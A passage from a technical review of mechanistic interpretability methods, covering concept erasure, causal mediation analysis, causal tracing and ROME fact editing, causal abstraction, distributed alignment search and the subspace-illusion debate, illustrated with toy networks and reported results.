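| LEACE | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

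Toker and colleagues apply LEACE only to the disease texts because erasing a symptom there clearly means that the patient doesn't have it. Every nurse has an age and every applicant has a level of education, so the activations with those concepts erased can't be compared with a real case. The same difficulty arose when researchers tried to delete grammatical number from BERT. LEACE also needs access to a model's activations, so its scores cover only three of the five models, and its small lead over rewriting is not an exact comparison.

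The low ranking of rewriting is the opposite of the result on CEBaB. It also seems to conflict with a theorem by Gat and colleagues that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always put the average effects of two concept changes in the right order. But the proof assumes that the approximate texts produce the same average output as the true counterfactuals, which may not hold when a language model has to estimate how one concept affects the others.

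Toker and colleagues suggest that rewriting did well on CEBaB because language models edit short texts much as people do, and the reference texts there were human edits. But their set-up may favour matching. The texts available for matching come from the same formulas, templates and language model as the reference texts, while a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the rewriting. They also chose a rewriting prompt that let the concepts influenced by the change vary, and called it the best of four. In their comparison, a prompt that held all other concepts fixed did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57. This difference is too small to change the ranking.

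The best matching method's advantage also depends on which model it explains. The method uses a DeBERTa encoder trained on the same task, and its error is only 0.16 when the explained model is also a DeBERTa model. For GPT-4o, its error is 0.48, a little below the 0.52 for matching on predicted concepts.

Researchers can also use the reference counterfactuals to measure directly how much a model's predictions depend on a person's race or gender. Toker and colleagues conclude that commercial language models' predictions change unusually little with such concepts, probably because of the models' later training. Most of their figures for GPT-4o support this, but the figure for race in the nurse interviews does not. Changing race there shifted GPT-4o's predicted probabilities by a total of 0.724, more than for any of the other four models and more than the 0.484 that the formulas imply.

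### What the number says about location

The size of an effect depends on how we measure the output. In the toy network, switching x1 on raises the score by 1.282 and switching x2 on raises it by 0.598, whatever the other input is. By this measure, x1 matters about twice as much as x2. But they matter equally for the true-or-false answer, because switching either input on changes the answer only when the other is 1. If the four input combinations are equally common, each input changes the answer in half the cases.

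Neither measure reveals where the network holds x1. Consider a second network:

h1 = 1.282·x1

h2 = 0.598·x2

score = h1 + h2 − 1.8

This network gives the same score as the original for every input, so each concept has the same effect on the output in both networks, however that effect is measured. But x1 affects only the first neuron in this network, while it affects both in the original. An interchange intervention on h1 can still distinguish the two networks, as it did for the pair that ablation could not distinguish.

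Measuring a concept's effect involves comparing only the network's inputs and outputs. If changing the food in a review changes the predicted rating, some activations in every layer on the way to the output must differ between the two texts, but the effect doesn't show which ones. A zero effect reveals even less, because the network that ignored the colour of the bars may still have encoded colour in its activations.

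Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, attach a small network to a frozen model and give each concept its own slot in that network. They train the network so that only the slots of concepts that are present affect its output. They can then change one slot and measure the effect, but they state that these effects are not claims about how inputs affect outputs. Because the slots belong to the added network, researchers have to intervene on the original model's own components to find out where it carries a concept's effect.

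## Which internal parts carry an effect from input to output?

Mediation analysis separates a cause's effect into the parts that pass along different routes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates this with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, an intermediate cause through which part of the drug's effect passes. In a neural network, a change to the input corresponds to the drug, and the mediator is an internal component, such as a neuron or an attention head.

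### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let x be the original input and x′ the changed one. Z(x) is the value the mediator takes on input x, and Y(x, z) is the output when the network receives x and we set the mediator to z. In this notation, Pearl's definitions are

total effect = Y(x′, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))

direct effect = Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x))

indirect effect = Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))

To measure the direct effect, we change the input from x to x′ but hold the mediator at its value under x. To measure the indirect effect, we keep the input at x and give the mediator the value it would have under x′. The first term of the indirect effect is therefore the output of an interchange intervention with x as the base and x′ as the source. The direct effect uses the same kind of intervention, with x′ as the base and x as the source.

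These quantities are hard to measure in people because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A network can process the same sentence repeatedly, so researchers can compute the quantities exactly.

In the toy network for "x1 and x2", take (0,1) as the base and switch x1 on:

| Run | h1 | h2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0,1) | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.202 | false |
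| Input (1,1) | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.080 | true |
| Input (0,1), h1 copied from (1,1) | 0.598 | 0.940 | −0.262 | false |
| Input (0,1), h2 copied from (1,1) | −0.342 | 1.282 | −0.860 | false |

The total effect on the score is 1.282. Of this, 0.940 is the indirect effect through h1, and the remaining 0.342 is the direct effect, which bypasses h1 and passes through h2.

The two neurons' indirect effects don't add up to the total effect if we measure the answer, counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0. The total effect is then 1, but copying either neuron alone leaves the answer "false", so each has an indirect effect of 0. Copying both gives an effect of 1.

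Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from x′ back to x. In a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In a non-linear system, the reverse change can have an effect of a different size. If we switch x1 off while h1 stays at 0.598, the answer goes from "true" to "false", an effect of −1. The indirect effect is 0, so the relation gives 0 − (−1) = 1, which is the correct total effect.

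One of Pearl's examples has the same structure. A patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Without aspirin the drug does nothing, so its direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the patient recovers when given the drug.

The direct and indirect effects can also add up to more than the total effect. If the toy network's last step subtracted 0.3 instead of 1.8, switching x1 on from (0,0) would change the answer through either neuron alone, so the direct, indirect and total effects would each be 1.

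If x is the corrupted input and x′ the ordinary one, the indirect effect is the amount that denoising a component restores, and the total effect minus the direct effect is the amount that noising it destroys. The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to the total effect if and only if noising and denoising give the same result.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models. They combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make prompts such as "The nurse said that", and gave these to GPT-2 models of several sizes. They then divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. For the nurse prompt, "he" had a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse"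 to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

Across all the professions, the total effect averaged 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest model, compared with 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. These figures don't measure stereotyping alone. A model that gave both pronouns the same probability after "nurse" would still favour "he" after "man", and with the same 13.1 its total effect would be 12.1.

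One study of attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". The possible continuations were "was caring", which fits a nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The mediators were the attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. In GPT-2 small, ten of the 144 heads together had as large an indirect effect as all 144, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The other 134 heads also play a role, but many of them reduce the effect, so part of what they do cancels out in the full set.

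The total effect here was small. It was 0.12 on all 160 sentences and 0.25 after the researchers dropped sentences with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, although they don't have to in a transformer.

The neuron experiments used the professions again, with interventions at the profession word. In GPT-2 small, changing the strongest 4 percent of neurons had the same effect as changing all of them, and 57 percent of those were in the word embeddings (the vectors that start each token's residual stream) or the first layer. The 4 percent figure is less striking because just under 8 percent was bound to be enough. Every profession was a single token, so replacing all the embedding values at that position is the same as replacing the word, and the embeddings make up one thirteenth of the neurons counted.

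The neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons combine synergistically. Some of the difference may come from the measure, because contributions that add in the logits multiply in a ratio of probabilities. If a hundred neurons each raise the ratio by 5 percent, their separate effects sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by about 131. This would hardly matter in the experiment on heads, where the effects are small, and the heads' separate effects did add up to within about 11 percent of their joint effect.

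The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in two other left-to-right language models. In BERT and similar models, the results depended on the method for scoring continuations of several words.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation to ask where a model recalls facts. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their procedure, causal tracing, uses three runs:

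1. In the clean run, give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and store all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise is three times as large as the embeddings' usual spread, so the model often loses the answer, "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, keep the noise but put back the clean activations at one token and one layer.

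The indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In the definitions above, x is the corrupted prompt and x′ is the clean one.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLP blocks added at that token brought back at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoration also had an effect in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

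The residual stream at layer 14 already holds much of the same information as layer 15, so we can't attribute 8.7 of the 18.6 points to layer 15 alone.

Meng and colleagues then restored a state while freezing that token's MLP blocks at their corrupted values, so that only paths avoiding those blocks could carry the effect. States in the lowest layers lost their influence, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern. This is good evidence that information about the subject passes through the middle MLP blocks. The researchers went further and hypothesised that these blocks store the facts, that they recognise the subject and add its memorised properties to the stream, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

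### How the corruption and the output measure change the result

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the tracing but corrupted the input by replacing the subject with another of the same kind, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", instead of adding noise. On 145 pairs of prompts, the peak in GPT-2 XL's middle MLP blocks was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, where it barely stood out.

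The researchers suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. When they added noise to the second "John", the name mover heads' average attention to "Mary" fell from 0.58 to 0.26, close to the 0.21 on the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference when they had replaced the name, but only about half of it when they had added noise.

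The choice of output measure can move the site to another token. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLP blocks at the subject's last token and divided them by the effects at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise is used to corrupt the input and the logit difference is the metric, the middle tokens have a larger effect than the last token, which is the focus of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis.

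Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the probability of the original answer fell to 0.03. Restoring a component could then lower that probability by at most 0.03, and they missed one of the two negative name movers. They found both using the logit difference, which can fall below zero.

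The results also depend on how many layers are restored at once. Meng and colleagues' MLP results come from restoring several adjacent layers together. In Zhang and Nanda's tests with noise, this gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the same layers' separate effects. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. The sharp peak therefore comes from a group of layers acting together.

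The components found also depend on which words researchers change. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while changing "Mary" and the first "John" revealed all three with almost every technique. This can happen because, by definition, a component that takes the same value on x and x′ has an indirect effect of zero, however much the model depends on it.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible, measuring the logit difference and testing single layers first, but they don't dismiss results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, replacing words produced a sharper peak than adding noise did.

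### Tracing facts in newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in 17 models, using noise to corrupt the input. In GPT and Llama models, early MLP blocks had the largest effects, much as in the original study. In a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention had the largest effects.

A second test did not clearly support this. When the researchers restored a state but kept early attention corrupted, the Qwen and DeepSeek models lost little of the recovery. Choe and colleagues think this test fails to suppress attention properly, and report that setting the outputs of five adjacent layers to zero confirms that attention matters. But the first two tests can disagree without either being faulty, because the first shows that clean attention output helps a corrupted run, while the second shows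 whether a state that is already clean still needs attention afterwards.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a different result for Qwen. The paper traced four models, including a Qwen model and masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the main early site was in the MLP blocks at the subject's last token. Early attention made only a secondary contribution in Qwen and in Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights. The peak was weaker in the diffusion models, so their recall seems to be more spread out. Findings about the last subject token have been largely consistent across these studies, but the relative importance of attention and MLP blocks in Qwen models is unsettled.

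The layer varies too. *Moir* (2026), which presents a method for editing facts, reports a peak at layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and finds recall most concentrated in Qwen3 and most spread out in OLMo2. The paper uses these traces to choose which layers to edit in each model, which is common practice but relies on a disputed assumption.

### Does the traced layer predict where an edit works?

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP block as a memory that returns a stored vector, the value, when it receives another vector, the key. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) ROME finds a key k for the subject and a value v that makes the model state the new fact, then changes the matrix to

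W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the error in the memory's current output. The new matrix satisfies W′k = v exactly and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. In one test, ROME changed the answer for 99.8 percent of the facts, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer succeeded for 99.6 percent, so success at changing an answer is weak evidence for a theory of how the model stores facts.

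*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked at a given layer for 652 facts in GPT-J. If facts were stored where tracing finds them, an edit should work best at the layer with the strongest trace for that fact. ROME and a related method normally edit layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, for example in layers 16 to 20. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger traces there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

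Those percentages need some care because ROME achieved, on average, over 96 percent of the largest possible change at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The paper's other experiments provide stronger evidence. They used four editing methods and also tested erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the model to state it despite a noisy subject. Layer choice explained less of the variation in these tests, 58.5 percent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the edit used the same noisy input as tracing does.

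The paper argues that tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run, while editing depends on where changing the weights can override that fact. It also says tracing identifies the right token, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

This result is compatible with Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any fact could equally well be stored in any one of the middle MLP layers. If so, an edit could succeed at a middle layer that doesn't currently hold the fact. But the conjecture doesn't explain why edits also work well outside the middle layers. And it weakens the editing evidence, because if it's true, a successful edit can't show which layer held the original fact. The experiments on truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* likewise suggest that successful edits don't show where information is stored, because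 the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, suggest why tracing and editing disagree. They looked for the smallest series of layers that has to process a subject before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can state a fact about it. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first find the earliest layer after which her name needs no further processing (layer 9 in their illustration). They then try to skip layers by passing the output of one layer straight to a much later one. The skipped layers receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so they can't supply the answer "German". In the illustration, the search can skip to layer 4 and from there to layer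 8.

For most facts, the path needed several layers and skipped others in between. When the search continued into deeper layers, it usually found at least one longer alternative. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works by changing a step that the subject's representation has to go through, whether or not the fact is stored there. Their method shows what the layers can do, which may differ from what they do in an ordinary run, where layer 8 receives its input from layer 7 and never directly from layer 4. A single peak for Llama-3.1-8B, such as the one in *Moir*, is still compatible with facts that need several layers, because an average over many facts doesn't show each fact's path.

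### Choosing the mediator

All these experiments require a decision about which parts to test. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey the options:

| Mediator | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer or MLP block | There are few to test | Which of its many features carries the effect |
| Neuron | It is the smallest ready-made part | Features spread over several neurons |
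| Attention head | It moves information between tokens | Which of the head's functions mattered |
| Direction or subspace found with labelled data | It can capture a spread-out feature | Anything the researcher didn't think to look for |
| Feature learned by a sparse autoencoder | It needs no prior hypothesis | Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct |

Researchers can test every layer, head or neuron in turn, but not every combination of them, and there are infinitely many directions. So they have to find directions by training, which adds parameters that are not part of the network. Training with labelled data limits the search to what somebody has already imagined. One group trained probes on a network that plays the board game Othello, expecting it to represent pieces as black or white. Later work found that it represents them as "mine" or "the opponent's", and the colours these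 refer to swap every turn. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they do not need labels, but someone has to interpret their features.

Even a single direction may be too simple to capture a whole feature. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week around a circle in two dimensions. Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing the unit of analysis by purpose. Layers, heads or neurons may be enough to find roughly where something happens, subspaces suit a test of a specific hypothesis, and learned features are a good starting point when there is no hypothesis yet.

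In the toy network, how much of the effect a mediator carries depends on which mediator is chosen. When x1 is switched on, again from the base (0,1), the layer as a whole carries all of the effect on the answer. This is true by construction, because the answer depends only on the layer. Neither neuron carries any of the effect alone. The rotated coordinate y1, which always equals x1, carries all of it, and y2 carries none. With y1 as the mediator, the direct effect is zero, and the direct and indirect effects again add up to the total effect, even though the answer is non-linear.

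But a direction that carries the whole effect doesn't have to represent x1. The score depends on the neurons only through their sum, h1 + h2. If we copy this sum from the source run and leave the difference between the neurons unchanged, the network gives the source's answer every time. The sum therefore carries the whole effect of x1, and also that of x2. Switching x2 distinguishes the sum from y1, because it raises the sum by 0.598 but doesn't change y1.

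## Are these methods all forms of interchange intervention?

Some of these methods are interchange interventions. Mediation analysis, for example, measures an indirect effect by copying a component's value from one run into another. Mean ablation and most forms of concept erasure are different because they can insert values that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues (2025) nonetheless bring all these methods under one theory, causal abstraction, by showing that each tests whether some small causal model correctly predicts how a network responds to interventions. These causal models differ greatly from method to method, so a network can pass one method's test and fail another's.

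### When a simple model describes a network

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. A neural network fits this definition, and so does the algorithm hypothesised for the toy network. The algorithm has a variable V1 that copies x1, a variable V2 that copies x2, and an answer that is true if V1 and V2 are both true.

To compare the algorithm with the network, a researcher needs a variable mapping. It assigns each algorithm variable its own group of network variables, translates the group's values into values of that algorithm variable, and leaves out any remaining network variables. In the toy network's rotated coordinates, V1 corresponds to y1, V2 to y2, and the answer to the score, where any positive score means "true".

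The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the mapping can translate,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's state and ω translates the intervention. For example, suppose the network receives the input (0,1) and we set y1 to 1. The score becomes 0.080, which τ translates to "true". The corresponding intervention in the algorithm sets V1 to true. V2 is already true, so the algorithm's answer is also "true".

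Some interventions on a network have no equivalent in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues work out what an activation means by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. y1 is 1 whenever V1 is true and 0 whenever V1 is false, so those two values have a meaning. No input makes y1 equal 0.5, so we can't use the algorithm to predict what the network does when y1 is set to 0.5. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because the values they insert always come from a run on a real input. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that using them is still a choice, because the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test.

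### The small model behind each method

A concept effect needs only two variables, a cause and an output. For CEBaB, these are food quality and the predicted rating, and the analysis drops everything between them. The resulting causal model has no internal variables, so it cannot distinguish two networks that respond to inputs in the same way.

Mediation analysis uses a chain from input to mediator to output. If the indirect effect through a component always equals the total effect, the component is a complete mediator, and the chain needs no direct arrow from input to output. The mediator's values are raw activations that are not translated into a concept, so the sum h1 + h2 in the toy network is a complete mediator for both inputs, although it represents neither.

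The model of concept erasure also has three variables, but they are arranged differently. The output depends on the input and on a yes-or-no variable for whether the concept has been erased. The model predicts the network's ordinary output if the concept has not been erased, and otherwise a degraded behaviour that the researcher has specified, such as failing to mention dogs in captions of dog pictures.

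Erasing x1 makes the toy network answer "false" to every input, and so does erasing x2. A small model that always answers "false" therefore describes both cases exactly, but it has no variable that holds the value of x1, so it can't describe what the network does with that value. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies try to determine whether a network uses a concept, without characterising how. An interchange intervention does distinguish the two inputs. With (0,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source, copying y1 gives "true" and copying y2 gives "false".

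Circuit analysis has the same arrangement, except that the yes-or-no variable records whether someone has ablated everything outside the circuit. If so, the model predicts that the behaviour under study survives, but it predicts nothing about other inputs. The toy network's four-edge circuit can therefore pass this test and still fail an interchange intervention, because the circuit test doesn't check what information the neurons carry.

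Causal scrubbing starts from a more detailed hypothesis, but uses it only to choose which inputs supply the replacement values. It never intervenes on the hypothesised algorithm and compares the results, so Geiger and colleagues give it the same three-variable model as circuit analysis.

| Method | Variables in the small model | Is it an interchange intervention? | What the model lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
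| Concept effect | cause, output | no, it changes the input | anything inside the network |
| Mediation analysis | input, mediator, output | yes, in its usual form | a meaning for the mediator's values |
| Concept erasure | input, "erased?", output | usually not | the concept's values |
| Circuit analysis | input, "rest ablated?", output | only with resample ablation | what each component carries |
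| Interchange interventions with an algorithm | all the algorithm's variables | yes | anything the algorithm omits |

The unification therefore gives the methods only a common form, in which a researcher chooses a small model, a set of interventions and a way to score the match between model and network. IIA, logit differences and KL divergence are different choices of score. The theory doesn't imply that the methods test the same hypothesis or that their scores are comparable.

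Whether an edit is an interchange intervention can depend on the network as well as the method. When INLP deletes x1 from the toy network, the edit is an interchange intervention because it gives y1 the value it has on any source input with x1 = 0. Setting y1 to its average of 0.5 would not be an interchange intervention.

### Distributed alignment search

The interchange intervention on y1 works because we know to rotate the toy network's axes by 20 degrees. In a trained network, a probe could suggest a direction, and researchers could then swap activations along that direction instead of deleting it, as INLP does. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the rotation on the swaps themselves:

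1. Write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables. Choose a layer and how many dimensions each variable may occupy.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs. Make each swap in the algorithm and record the answer it predicts.
3. Run the network on both inputs. Rotate the layer's activations with a matrix R, replace the chosen coordinates of the base run with those of the source run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
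4. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network gives the predicted answer a higher probability. Leave the network's own weights unchanged.

If the variable occupies one dimension, with a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

Training minimises

L(R) = Σ CE(network's output after the swap, algorithm's answer after the swap)

where the sum runs over the pairs and CE is the cross-entropy, a standard loss that is large when the network gives the predicted answer a low probability.

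Someone must propose the algorithm in advance, because DAS only searches the network for representations of the algorithm's variables. DAS also needs enough pairs of inputs for which swapping a variable's value between them changes the algorithm's answer.

More than one direction can give a perfect IIA. In the toy network, all sixteen swaps for x1 succeed along any direction between about 14 and 23 degrees from the h1 axis, but 20 degrees is the only angle at which every swap reproduces the activations of a real input.

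### Equality and word meaning

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks that compare two pairs of objects. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. They tested three algorithms, which all solve the task perfectly but store different intermediate results. The table gives the best IIA in the first layer, where guessing would score about 0.5:

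| What the algorithm stores | DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the DAS result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| The first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Without the rotation, a researcher would have rejected the best-fitting algorithm. That algorithm's highest IIA was 0.67 by the second layer, so the two comparisons are available separately only early in the network.

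They also looked inside the subspace for the left pair to test whether it only stored the objects for a later comparison. Using a second rotation, they found no trace of the first object there (IIA 0.51). The same check gave the opposite result for a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect match (IIA 1.00) for an algorithm that stores whether the first word implies the second. But DAS could also align part of that subspace with the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Despite the perfect match, the subspace apparently held the two words rather than the relation between them.

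These figures are the best of three training runs, measured on the training data, so they are somewhat optimistic. As a check, the researchers applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights. It failed to raise the IIA in small networks but succeeded when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because large networks contain more chance structure that the search can use.

### Alpaca and the price task

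Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that is now several generations old. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. Alpaca had to say whether a price fell between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and answered correctly 85 percent of the time. The researchers tested four algorithms:

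| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms clearly fit better. Each figure is the highest across all the layers and token positions tested, so chance could have inflated it, but transfer tests make chance an unlikely explanation. A rotation trained with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 worked equally well for 2.51 and 5.51, with an IIA of 0.95. Rotations also kept an IIA of 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

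Results from a model of the same design with random weights show why the transfer tests matter. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69 on this model, close to the 0.66 expected from always giving the most common answer. On the transfer tests, its IIA fell to zero.

A low IIA is harder to interpret because, as Wu and colleagues note, the search could miss a variable that the network represents non-linearly, and the right algorithm may not be among those tested.

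A single algorithm may not describe how a network handles every input. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and looked for each number, each partial sum and the total. They could find the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, but never perfectly.

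They therefore combined algorithms, letting different inputs follow different ones, and left some inputs unexplained. Explaining more inputs lowered the IIA. A hypothesis with little content can also score highly. An algorithm that stores only the final total had a perfect IIA at every layer, because the subspace could carry everything that affects the answer.

### The subspace illusion

DAS searches for a direction that changes the output in the desired way, and such a direction may play no part in the network's ordinary computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three neurons:

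(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2·h2 + h3

The signal goes through h3. The first neuron varies with x but has no effect on the output, so it is called disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant.

Suppose we swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h3 would give the same output, but this swap doesn't change h3. The difference in h1 between the two inputs activates the dormant neuron h2 because the direction includes both neurons.

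Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. They used DAS to search for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name, once in the neurons of the MLP block in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and once in the residual stream after that layer. In the table, a fall of more than 100 percent in the logit difference means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average, which was the aim of the swap.

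| What they copied | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that the block's output weights can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying one direction within the MLP block has a large effect, while copying the whole block has almost none. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which the block's output weights ignore, also eliminates most of its effect. By contrast, copying the residual-stream direction still lowers the logit difference by 127.5 percent after its disconnected part is removed.

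The illusion may also explain why successful fact edits don't reveal where a model stores a fact. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction is approximately equivalent to an edit like ROME's. Such an edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard the effect as a fact about how networks represent information, which a good method should discover. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it rejects h3, the direction everyone agrees is genuine. Removing the disconnected part of h3's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 percent of the full effect.

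That calculation depends on leaving the vector at its original length of 0.447. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping along the line it spans, which requires rescaling the vector to length 1. Here the line points the same way as the output weights, so the swap copies the output and gives 5. Rescaling removes the problem in this example, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the problem worse.

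Rescaling doesn't fix the test in this network, however, because it also gives the allegedly illusory direction its full effect. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as h3. Neither version of the test identifies the right direction in a network with one output. GPT-2's MLP block has 768 outputs, which provides more information for the test.

Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the search found nothing, because the intervention changed only 4.2 percent of answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too strict a measure, because several components contribute to the answer and three with effects this large would together change it. Makelov and colleagues' comparison with the whole block is stronger evidence than either measure alone, and it doesn't depend on the disputed test.

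Both sides accept that the direction affects the output, and that another part of the block may normally cancel its effect. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many MLP blocks would contain real representations that cancel perfectly. Swapping the whole block is a simple way to check what it contributes in an ordinary run.

### Activations that no input produces

The swapped activations (3, 2, 1) could never arise in an ordinary run of the three-neuron network, because h2 is always 0. An interchange intervention copies a natural value into the chosen part of a layer, but combining that value with the rest of the base run can produce an unnatural whole. Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay within the range of activations that inputs can produce, but this is guaranteed only when researchers copy an entire layer.

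Leaving that range is sometimes harmless. Swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, but the only mismatch involves h1, which has no effect on the output. In the swap that causes the illusion, the unnatural value is in h2, which does affect the output. In the toy network for "x1 and x2", the one swap of h1 that fails also gives the neurons a pair of values that no input produces, whereas swapping y1 never creates such a pair.

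Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to control what a model writes. It can change an activation that is the same for every input, whereas an interchange intervention on that activation would do nothing. Geiger and colleagues concluded in 2025 that steering may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons. The three-neuron example complicates the distinction between steering and interchange interventions, because swapping h2 alone does nothing, but swapping along a direction that includes h2 changes it from 0 to 2.

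### Non-linear mappings can fit too much

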